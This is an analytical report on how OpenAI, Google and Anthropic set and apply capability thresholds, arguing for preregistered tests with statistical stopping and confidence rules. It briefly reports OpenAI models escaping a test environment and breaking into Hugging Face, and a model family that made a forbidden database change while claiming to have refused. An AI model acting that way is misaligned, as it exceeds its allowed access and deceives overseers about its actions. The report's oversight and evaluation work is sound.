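Requiring the pace to be sustained prevents one lucky month from causing a halt, but it also delays the warning. At five times the 2024 pace, three months would bring as much progress as 15 months did at the 2024 rate, and six months would bring as much as two and a half years. OpenAI could build three to six new generations of models before it met this condition for stopping. The company acknowledges this delay, calling the measure a "lagging indicator".

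OpenAI calls the other sign, "a superhuman research-scientist agent", a leading indicator, since such a model could exist before the acceleration shows up in anyone's figures. But OpenAI does not define "superhuman". A model might write better code than every researcher at the company and still choose poor experiments, and two honest assessors could disagree about whether it was superhuman. OpenAI also has an earlier threshold for self-improvement, called High, which a model reaches when it helps as much as giving each of the company's researchers a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. At that point the company requires stronger security but no pause.

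### Google's alert threshold

Google calls its main thresholds critical capability levels. Each is the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by some foreseeable route. The levels for machine-learning research mark the point where a model's research ability could, if people manage it badly, reduce society's overall ability to deal with AI risks. Nobody can measure that directly, so whether Google decides a model has reached one of these levels depends heavily on what it treats as evidence.

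Google runs what it calls early warning evaluations, and it may also look at how much AI has sped up its own research. A determined attacker might get more help with weapons from a model than Google's testers did, but Google does not expect any other group to try significantly harder than it does to use models for AI research. It therefore has good reason to use its own experience as evidence. Unfortunately, this makes a company's private record of its own productivity some of the best evidence available.

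Google sets an alert threshold to flag when a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The threshold can draw on test results, expert opinion and "other sources of information", and Google's framework gives no value for it. Once a model reaches the threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. If Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant, the plan may include updating the alert threshold. That could be the right response if a test was too easy, but an outsider could not tell whether Google changed the threshold for that reason or only because a model had reached it.

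Google may keep developing a model that has reached the critical level for machine-learning research. Before releasing it, or putting it to high-risk use inside the company, Google must judge that its safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level. It makes this judgment with the help of a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It must also apply the security level it recommends, or otherwise judge its security adequate. Google would break this commitment by releasing a model whose risk it had judged unacceptable or had not judged, and outsiders would probably learn of either only from an insider. An analysis of the April 2026 version, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the lower thresholds that Google added but criticises the framework's reliance on "internal judgment with limited external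 accountability".

### Anthropic's doubling

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, set its research threshold at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. Even with these figures, Anthropic acknowledged in April, the threshold could be read in two ways. It might mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, or doubling the productivity of researchers. Anthropic said it had meant capabilities.

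The two readings are far apart, as Anthropic's own illustration shows. Suppose that in a normal year a company triples both the computing power it trains with and the efficiency of its algorithms, which together give a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If computing power still only triples, the algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one year.

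Tripling the pace of discovery takes more than triple the labour, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which labour and experimental computing matter equally, so the labour required is the square of the speed-up, and a threefold speed-up needs nine times the labour. Cotra puts the plausible range at roughly four to nine times, rising to nearer ten after some months because researchers use up the easy discoveries first. The exact figures depend heavily on the model, but a laboratory whose researchers had become twice as productive would have crossed the threshold on one reading and fallen far short of it on the other.

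Version 3.4, in force since July 2026 and still current on Anthropic's website in December, replaces the old formula with two routes to the threshold. A model meets the first if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at twice both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must be likely to lead to further acceleration. Steady progress does not count, even if Anthropic believes that progress would have collapsed without AI. The company concedes in its changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

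Several people applied this definition in the autumn of 2026 and reached different conclusions. METR had access to a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's public report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR got a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures, and that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards "not crossed". Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the private evidence, read METR's public assessment in October and concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

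On 10 November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. The word "expect" has the advantage of letting a company act on a forecast, since one that waits for the figures will sometimes act too late. Anthropic had admitted in an earlier filing that it noticed a past acceleration only afterwards. But a forecast is much harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. Zinner points out that the filing does not specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

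Crossing the threshold does not commit Anthropic to stop. The company plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour, among other measures. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it cannot promise to follow them on its own. One consequence of crossing the threshold is easy to check. If a risk report covers models past the threshold and its public version omits information readers need to assess its conclusions, Anthropic must show the private version to at least one outside reviewer and ask that reviewer to publish findings.

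### How twelve frameworks scored

The three largest developers are not unusually vague. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs its own decisions. They gave each company a percentage score on each criterion, along with quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, then weighted the criteria to get an overall score.

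Anthropic came first with 34 percent and Cohere last with 8, and the median was 18. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. These scores predate the 2026 versions of Anthropic's and Google's frameworks. They also measure whether a commitment appears in a document, not whether it is good or whether the company keeps it, and the assessors acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement. Someone who thinks aviation is a poor model for a young technology would expect low totals, but the detailed findings don't depend on the comparison with aviation.

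Most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for their most important actions, including pausing development. It is often unclear who has the final say. Many companies promise to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them now, so nobody can judge in advance whether they would be enough. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are more useful for a company's own work on risk than for holding the company to account.

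Vague wording now matters legally as well. Most of these commitments are voluntary, but California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. A company that says only that it "may" do something cannot violate that statement by not doing it, so the law gives companies a reason to promise less unless regulators also set a minimum standard for the wording.

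### Do the companies need this much flexibility?

Anthropic says in its 2026 policy that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. It stopped using prespecified evaluations in 2024, arguing that a fixed test may miss a new danger or wrongly flag a harmless model, and that its most accurate tests change too often for the board to approve each one. Google reserves the right to choose safeguards after a model has reached a threshold, because it cannot always anticipate which will be appropriate. OpenAI treats any single round of test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to bring out a model's abilities.

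Rigid rules can make safety testing worse. Anthropic's original policy called for evaluations every three months, and in 2024 the company reported that it had finished one round three days late because its staff were improving the tests. It found that the schedule had pushed teams to test often rather than well, and extended the interval to six months. But Anthropic could report the breach, and readers could see how trivial it was, only because the policy set a specific interval. If the policy had called for evaluations "as appropriate", nobody could have said whether the company was late.

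Immature science explains vagueness about risk analysis much better than vagueness about governance. Stelling and colleagues found that a company combining the best practices of all twelve would score only 39 percent on risk analysis, as one would expect if nobody yet knows how to do it well. On governance, the same combination would score 75 percent, but the median company scores 20, the widest gap of the four areas. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Companies don't need new science to appoint an internal auditor or say who can order a pause, and other industries have done both for decades.

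Anthropic also argues that a developer that paused alone might only let less careful rivals set the pace. That may justify promising less, but it doesn't justify being unclear about what was promised. Uncertainty about tests doesn't justify keeping them secret either, since a company can replace its evaluations as often as it likes and still publish each new one before running it.

### What is public and what is checkable

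In the table, "checkable" means that someone with only public information could establish whether that part of the commitment had been met.

| Part | OpenAI: Critical self-improvement | Google: critical level for machine-learning research | Anthropic: automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Public, not checkable: no measure of a "generational" improvement | Public, not checkable: depends partly on Google's private record of its own progress | Public, not checkable: no named measure of overall capabilities |
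| Trigger | Partly public: a fifth of the 2024 time is stated, but test scores that would count are not | Not public: no value for the alert threshold | Partly public: twice the normal rate, but no named evaluations |
| Evidence | Mostly private: outsiders see release dates and published test results | Mostly private | Partly public: redacted risk reports and outside reviews |
| Who decides | Public: OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of its Safety Advisory Group | Public in outline: Google's internal governance bodies | Public: the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
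| Response | Public, not checkable: halt development until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard | Public, not checkable: safeguards that Google judges sufficient before release or high-risk internal use | Partly checkable: outsiders can see whether a review appears, but not whether internal logging is complete |

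## What must be fixed in advance for a trigger to count as preregistered?

OpenAI doesn't publish the test scores that would suggest one of its models has crossed a threshold, and Anthropic no longer specifies its decisive evaluations in advance. Both companies can see a model's results before they tell anyone which results would be worrying. Medical researchers used to have the same freedom. They could record a drug's effect on deaths, strokes, blood pressure and many other outcomes, then write up whichever had improved. If a useless drug has a 5 percent chance of appearing to improve each of ten unrelated outcomes, it has about a 40 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of appearing to improve at least one.

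Researchers who preregister a study publish a dated record of the hypothesis, the measure and the decision rule before they see the data. They can still explore other outcomes afterwards, but readers know which one they chose in advance.

A drug researcher wants to find an effect, but a company about to release a model would usually rather not find one, and it can avoid doing so by testing only a few tasks without trying very hard. Some of medicine's rules therefore have to be reversed before they fit AI.

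### The record in medicine and psychology

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared 55 large trials of heart drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Researchers had not registered their outcomes in advance for any of the 30 trials published before 2000, and 17 of those trials (57 percent) reported a significant benefit on the main outcome. All 25 trials published in 2000 or later were registered before publication, and only 2 of them (8 percent) reported a significant benefit on the main outcome.

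In 12 of the 25 registered trials, researchers found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than the main outcome. If they had been free to choose the main outcome at the end, almost half of the trials might have counted as successes. Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the change. Ordinary heart care had also improved, which makes a new treatment's benefit harder to detect, and the Institute had become more involved in designing its trials. They doubt that tougher comparisons explain the change, since about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods.

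Some psychology journals go further than registration by offering registered reports, in which the journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish the study before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel and colleagues, 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary papers. Researchers reported support for that hypothesis in 96 percent of the ordinary papers and 44 percent of the registered reports. Part of the gap may arise because researchers choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt, but a 96 percent success rate is hard to believe in any field that tests uncertain ideas.

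Preregistration without that review seems to do less. *Preregistration in practice* describes two comparisons that combined the two kinds and found smaller gaps in the share of positive results, 64 percent against 79 in one and 48 percent against 66 in the other. Its own comparison, published in 2023, found no robust evidence that preregistration stops researchers from trying different analyses until one gives the result they want. Having an outsider question the plan before the study may matter more than recording when the plan was written.

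Somebody also has to compare the final report with the plan. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) did this for every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. They accepted any change that the researchers had declared, and still found that 58 of 67 trials needed a correction. The reports contained an average of 5.4 undeclared new outcomes. The team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published none, although all five journals had endorsed guidelines that require researchers to declare such changes.

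Psychologists did no better at first. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) checked 27 studies that had earned a journal's badge for preregistration. Two followed their plans completely, one disclosed every departure, and the other 24 had at least one departure that was not fully disclosed, though some of these were trivial. More discouragingly, Claesen and colleagues had to leave out another 11 plans, four because they could not tell which document was the final plan and seven because the plans lacked basic details such as a sample size or an analysis. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that only 28 percent of the papers checked had followed the plan or disclosed every change.

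### Choosing a test worth registering

*Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* argues that a statistical test can only be as informative as the link between the theory and the statistical model, and that preregistering the analysis does little to improve a weak link. *Preregistration is hard, and worthwhile* replies that preregistration reduces flexibility researchers had not noticed they were using.

The critics' point applies fairly strongly to AI. A company could preregister a multiple-choice biology quiz, set the danger threshold at 90 percent, follow the plan exactly and learn very little about whether its model can help someone make a weapon. Preregistering a test doesn't make it severe in Mayo's sense. But without a rule fixed in advance, a company can explain away the result of even a severe test, so it needs both.

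Karnofsky's 2024 paper on tripwires (his word for thresholds) gives five criteria for choosing the capability in the first place:

- There is a plausible account of how a model with the capability would endanger society.
- Reducing the danger could require difficult safeguards. If a cheap fix exists, developers can apply it straight away and don't need a conditional promise.
- The potential damage is very high, even allowing for how others would respond. Karnofsky's example of something that may not qualify is fraud, because banks would improve their defences after the early cases.
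- The description is specific enough to guide the design of a limit eval.
- The capability might emerge fairly soon.

He proposes six candidates: helping a nonexpert make a chemical or biological weapon, improving a state's programme for such weapons, raising a middling state's cyber operations to the level of the best intelligence services, greatly speeding up the discovery of software flaws, making professional persuasion much cheaper, and automating AI research.

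The requirement about limit evals matters most for preregistration. A tester can't measure "dangerously persuasive", so Karnofsky uses the effect per dollar spent. Researchers have already estimated what it costs to change a vote through television advertising or canvassing. An expert in persuasion could design a campaign around the model, try it on randomly assigned volunteers, and compare its cost per vote with those estimates. A company could register a threshold, such as a tenth of the usual cost per vote, and critics could dispute it before anyone ran the experiment.

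The criterion about damage is much harder to apply. Karnofsky acknowledged that nobody had yet published an in-depth threat model for any of his candidates. A company should therefore register its reasons for linking a score to a danger along with the score. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends the same, and adds that evaluators should agree on thresholds while designing a test rather than debate them during the test.

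### When may the testers stop?

Researchers running a long drug trial want to look at the results before the end so they can stop if the drug is killing people or clearly saving them. But each look adds another chance of a false alarm. If they test a useless drug once at the 5 percent significance level, they have a 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it has an effect. If they look five times at equal intervals and stop at the first significant result, that chance rises to about 14 percent. This is lower than the 23 percent (1 − 0.95⁵) for five separate trials because each look includes all the patients from the earlier ones. In the simulations in *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, the false-alarm rate exceeded 8 percent with two looks and 11 percent with four.

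Statisticians correct for this by demanding stronger evidence at each look, and they have to set the requirements before the trial begins. Stuart Pocock's rule uses the same strict level every time. The rule of Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming makes stopping extremely hard at first and then relaxes. It measures the difference between the two groups in standard errors, a unit for the size of difference that chance typically produces. At look k out of K, the difference must exceed

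c × √(K/k)

standard errors, where c is a constant chosen to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5 percent. For five looks c is about 2.04, so researchers need 4.56 standard errors to stop at the first look and 2.04 at the last. A single test at the end would need 1.96. The table converts these requirements into p-values, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the drug does nothing.

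| Look | Same 5% test each time | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.84% |
| 4 | 5% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 5% | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| Overall false-alarm rate | about 14% | 5% | 5% |

The O'Brien–Fleming correction adds little to the sample size a trial needs. *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy*, the plan for a trial about when to start treating kidney failure in intensive care, allowed for three looks at the data, which raised the number of patients needed from 546 to 560.

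A data monitoring committee of doctors and statisticians, independent of the sponsor, usually reviews a trial's interim results for each group while the researchers stay blind to them. The committee follows a charter that sets the review schedule and the stopping boundaries, and it recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial. In 2002 such a committee recommended ending the Women's Health Initiative trial of oestrogen plus progestin about three years early, because breast cancers had crossed the boundary set for that harm and the overall risks exceeded the benefits. A smaller trial can appoint one person instead, as the psychosis trial *To continue or not to continue?* did with an independent statistician.

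An AI company makes the reverse mistake if it watches the scores come in and stops testing once they look harmless. In the A/B testing simulations, stopping early because no effect had appeared led to fewer false alarms but made testers much less likely to detect a real effect. The simplest remedy is to set the number of tasks in advance and finish all of them.

If the tasks are expensive to run, testers can use methods designed for early stopping. *CELEUS* (2026) constructs confidence intervals that remain valid whenever the tester decides to stop. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) ends testing once the estimate is precise enough, whether or not the result is favorable. This works only if testers don't use earlier results to choose later tasks and the model doesn't change during the test. The paper recommends shuffling the tasks, which Inspect, a popular testing program, does only if the user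 turns that option on.

A stopping rule also needs a deadline. The statistician Abraham Wald devised a method for wartime factory inspection in which inspectors kept sampling until the evidence clearly favoured one of two conclusions. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* points out that they might never finish if the truth lay between the two. A company could likewise leave its evaluation unfinished indefinitely while it sold the model.

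### "Not shown" and "ruled out"

Suppose a company considers a model dangerous if it can solve at least half of a certain class of hacking tasks. Testers draw 40 tasks at random from that class, and the model solves 12, or 30 percent. Another 40 tasks would probably have given a somewhat different figure, so the testers calculate an exact 95 percent confidence interval. Its upper end is the success rate p at which a model would have only a 2.5 percent chance of solving 12 tasks or fewer:

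Σ (from i = 0 to 12) C(40, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)⁴⁰⁻ⁱ = 0.025

Here C(40, i) is the number of ways to choose i tasks out of 40. The solution, 46.5 percent, is the upper end of the interval. The same calculation for 12 tasks or more gives the lower end, 16.6 percent. The interval lies entirely below 50 percent, so the testers have ruled out that the model, as they ran it, reaches the threshold.

| Tasks solved | Exact 95% interval | Is a rate of 50% or more ruled out? | Is a rate above 50% shown? |
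|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 40 | 16.6% to 46.5% | Yes | No |
| 18 of 40 | 29.3% to 61.5% | No | No |
| 26 of 40 | 48.3% to 79.4% | No | No |
| 28 of 40 | 53.5% to 83.4% | No | Yes |
| 3 of 10 | 6.7% to 65.2% | No | No |

In a test of 40 tasks with a threshold of 50 percent, 13 or fewer successes rule out that the model is above the threshold, and 27 or more show that it is. A result from 14 to 26 is inconclusive, so what the company must do depends on how the trigger is worded. If the company promised to act when tests show that the model is above the threshold, it may release a model that solved 26 tasks. If it promised to act unless tests rule that out, it must act even if the model solved only 14.

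The two wordings also give the company opposite incentives when it chooses the size of the test. Under the "shown" rule, it could guarantee a pass by using just five tasks, because even a model that solved all five would have an interval starting at 47.8 percent, which is below the threshold. Under the "ruled out" rule, a small test hurts the company. With 40 tasks, a model can solve at most 13 if the result is to rule the threshold out, and a model with a true success rate of 30 percent has only about a 70 percent chance of doing so. With 100 tasks, its chance of ruling the threshold out rises to about 98 percent. A company that believes its model is harmless can therefore expect to benefit from paying for a larger test.

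The interval accounts only for chance variation in which tasks the testers drew and in how the model performed on them, not for poor prompting or missing tools.

A laboratory trial with human volunteers shows the same gap between the two conclusions. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete harmless tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use leading AI models from mid-2025 with the safety filters switched off, and half had only the ordinary internet. This trial is close to what Karnofsky means by a limit eval. The preregistered main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) completed them.

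The trial did not show that AI helped, but it did not rule out a substantial benefit. The 95 percent interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have more than doubled a novice's chances. The upper end is a benefit of about six percentage points. A company that had promised to relax its red line only if the upper end fell below five points would have had to keep the line.

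Preregistration mattered here because the data also contained a more alarming result, which researchers who wanted to raise the alarm could have made their headline. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80 percent of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63 percent of those without it, a statistically significant difference. Hong and colleagues reported this as a secondary result, along with a post hoc estimate that AI increases success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4-fold. They concluded that the models had given a modest benefit without substantially increasing completion of the whole procedure.

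### How many tries?

The company has to fix in advance both the number of tests and how it will combine the results, because it could choose whichever is left open to favour itself. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20 percent chance of scoring below the trigger threshold on any one test, and the tests are independent. If the company may run the test up to five times and keep the lowest score, the model has a 67 percent chance of passing (1 − 0.8⁵). If all five scores must be below the threshold, the chance falls to 0.03 percent (0.2⁵). But under that stricter rule, a harmless model with a 90 percent chance of passing each test would pass all five only 59 percent of the time.

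Running a test more times makes it stronger if a single dangerous result is enough to count. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, had nine models work as agents with access to simulated business databases, running each task between 8 and 32 times. For the models used to develop the test, a single run missed the danger 80 percent of the time, averaged over the combinations of model and task that had caused damage at least once. The most capable model caused damage on only one task, in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a tester would need 18 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing the damage at least once.

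Khurdi fixed the criteria for each claim before running the test on a fresh set of models. The figure on missed dangers, for example, required at least eight damaging combinations. The test produced only five, so Khurdi reported the new figure (57.5 percent) as too weak to confirm the old one. Khurdi's results also show why the plan must define what counts as a success. One family of models made a forbidden change while claiming to have refused. Anyone who graded the transcripts would have recorded a safe refusal, but Khurdi's software found the damage by comparing the databases before and after each run.

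### What goes into the registration

A date on a plan proves little if the company has already run the test in private. Drug researchers can't see results until they have treated patients, but anyone with access to a model can try it in minutes. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest registering the plan before the model exists. They tested the idea on questions with known answers. For example, they had models look for AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so any setup that found much of it was wrong. Seven of their setups produced false results on an existing model, but six of those seven no longer did on the first eligible model released after they registered.

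Seven setups are not many, but the principle carries over. A company should register its trigger before it finishes training the model, and define which models count precisely enough that an outsider can tell. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks for a public plan even earlier, before anyone builds the evaluation. For the hacking tasks above, a full registration might look like this:

| Item | What the company registers |
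|---|---|
| Date | 1 March, on a public registry it does not control, before training ends |
| Model | The next model it trains with more than a stated amount of computing power, tested without safeguards |
| Tasks | 40 unpublished tasks that an outside laboratory draws at random from a larger pool, with a cryptographic commitment to the list |
| Effort | At least 600 hours of the laboratory's work on prompts and tools, and at least $1,000 of computing per task |
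| Score | The model solves a task if it takes control of the target machine in any of five attempts; the laboratory inspects the machine |
| Confidence rule | The threshold is ruled out if the exact 95 percent interval lies wholly below 50 percent, which means 13 tasks or fewer |
| Retests | None, unless the laboratory finds a technical fault; it then runs 40 fresh tasks once and publishes both results |
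| Decider | The laboratory's director applies the rule, and the company cannot overrule the result |
| Deadline | 30 days after training ends; if there is no result, the company treats the threshold as reached |
| Response | No release until an outside team has tried for 300 hours to defeat the safeguards, has failed, and has published its report |
| Deviations | A public log with the date of, and reason for, every change |

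The company cannot publish the tasks, because its developers could train the model on them. It can instead publish a cryptographic commitment, which is a short string computed from the task list and a random number. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), the string reveals nothing about the list, and nobody can later pass off a different list as the original. After the test, the company gives the list and the random number to a reviewer, who recomputes the string and checks that it matches the published one.

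This proves only that the list existed on that date. A dishonest company could publish commitments to ten lists and reveal the one on which its model happened to do worst, so the registration has to name a single list. The company could also test one model and sell another. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) explains how a commitment to the model itself can prevent that switch. In *Double Blind Evals* (2026), evaluators ran a secret benchmark on a leading company's private model inside secured hardware, without handing over the questions or receiving the model. The method still requires some trust, because outsiders can't reproduce the operating system builds it runs on.

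It matters who holds the plan, because if only the researchers hold it, readers have to trust them about its date. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) describes its work as preregistered, but says openly that the researchers fixed the plan in their own files and did not lodge it with a third party. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological dangers, asks companies to state which results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, companies must also say whether they registered this in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party.

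McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented company that raises its risk rating if a model meets at least three of five conditions. Two of the conditions are that the model raises novices' success rate by 30 percentage points and that more than half of an expert panel wants stronger safeguards. Both can be checked, but the rule for combining the conditions deserves as much scrutiny as the numbers. If a model raised novices' success rate by 60 points and the whole panel wanted stronger safeguards, the rating would still not change unless the model met at least one of the other three conditions.

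The registration sets a minimum for testing effort because a company can get a low score by trying less hard. McCaslin and colleagues want reports to describe the prompts, tools, any extra training and compute limits, so that readers can judge whether a determined attacker would have done better. A maximum would be a mistake because it would stop testers from following up a worrying result.

Plans will still go wrong, and changes to them should be logged. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) has a decision rule and three later amendments, all published as dated entries. The experimenters made one amendment because a model's provider had rejected a setting they planned to use. They posted each amendment before the runs it affected, so readers can see that those results did not prompt it.

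Anthropic objected that fixed tests may miss a new danger or wrongly flag a harmless model. A company can deal with the first problem by letting any strong evidence set off the trigger, while allowing only the registered test to clear the model. The second problem is harder because, if the test turns out to be flawed, the company has to repair it, register the new version and run it on fresh tasks while competitors keep releasing models. Having a second set of tasks ready can shorten the delay, but the company will still sometimes hold back a harmless model for several weeks.

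## What happened when models reached the thresholds?

When models began to reach the companies' thresholds, tests often could neither show that a model had crossed one nor rule it out. In May 2025, as Anthropic prepared to release Claude Opus 4, it had not established that the model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. Its policy at the time required it to treat a model as above a threshold unless it could show that the model was below it. On the public record, Anthropic complied by releasing Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It added classifiers to block answers that would help with such weapons, and it made the model's weights harder to steal.

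OpenAI did something similar for biological risks. It announced stronger safeguards in June 2025 as its models approached the High threshold. In July it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, as having reached that threshold, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon.

Acting on doubt is cautious, but the doubt may never end. More than a year later, OpenAI was still treating its newest model as High in biology as a precaution. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, gives the indicative thresholds that the framework leaves out:

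| Biology test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct because a model that declines to answer may still know the answer. Astra is above the threshold on three tests with this rule and on two without it. OpenAI thinks that two of the four tests may be saturated, meaning they no longer distinguish between strong models, and is considering retiring them. It adds that laboratory studies with human volunteers "may ultimately change this conclusion". This is an incomplete revision condition because OpenAI specifies the kind of study but not what result would change the conclusion.

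### A disputed condition

In December 2025, OpenAI said in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* that it was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. The first model it treated as High was GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026. For models at that level, OpenAI's framework lists protections against misalignment (the model acting against its developers' intentions) to put in place before large-scale internal use. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of skipping these protections and so breaking the California law that holds companies to their own frameworks.

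Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports OpenAI's answer that it needs these protections only if a model combines high cyber risk with "long-range autonomy", meaning that it can work for long stretches without human direction. The framework mentions that combination in the column that describes the risk, but the column of required safeguards contains no such condition. OpenAI called its own wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, which was the release that depended on the clarification.

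Even if OpenAI read the text correctly, its evidence is questionable. It said that the model "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy on substitute tests, but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. OpenAI left out safeguards in this case because nobody had demonstrated the danger, although it had added them in biology because it could not rule the danger out. The framework did not specify which rule applied. The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

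### Astra, from warning to release

In July 2026, two OpenAI models got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable unreleased model. Nolan (2026) reported that several critics thought the models had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The founder of the Midas Project agreed but conceded that the threshold's requirement for exploits "of all severity levels" left room for dispute. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold. It later said it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

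OpenAI first said that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in a different model, Astra, which it says had no part in the break-in. It announced this on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), having reached the conclusion the night before. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements, and said it would ask government agencies and outside safety organisations to test the model.

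On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold, and many Astra jobs were waiting for better security. OpenAI said it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It restarted the large run on 28 August, designated Astra Critical on 1 September and released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

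OpenAI gathered better evidence in those weeks. Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 newly disclosed flaws. Astra also did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that test. OpenAI's experts then had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra broke the browser in 29 hours, but that copy turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to break the official version. It broke the operating system within 12 hours.

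### The threshold or the break-in?

*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. Much of the slowdown followed from the break-in rather than the Critical threshold.

OpenAI's accounts of the two-week pause differ in emphasis. On 18 August, it cited the break-in and the early evidence about Astra. It also told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". On 1 September, it wrote that it had paused the training "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" to strengthen its training infrastructure.

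The dates support the September account. If the pause lasted a full two weeks and was over when OpenAI disclosed it on 18 August, it began by 4 August, at least two days before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes an OpenAI engineer telling a security conference that week that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

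| What OpenAI did | When | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
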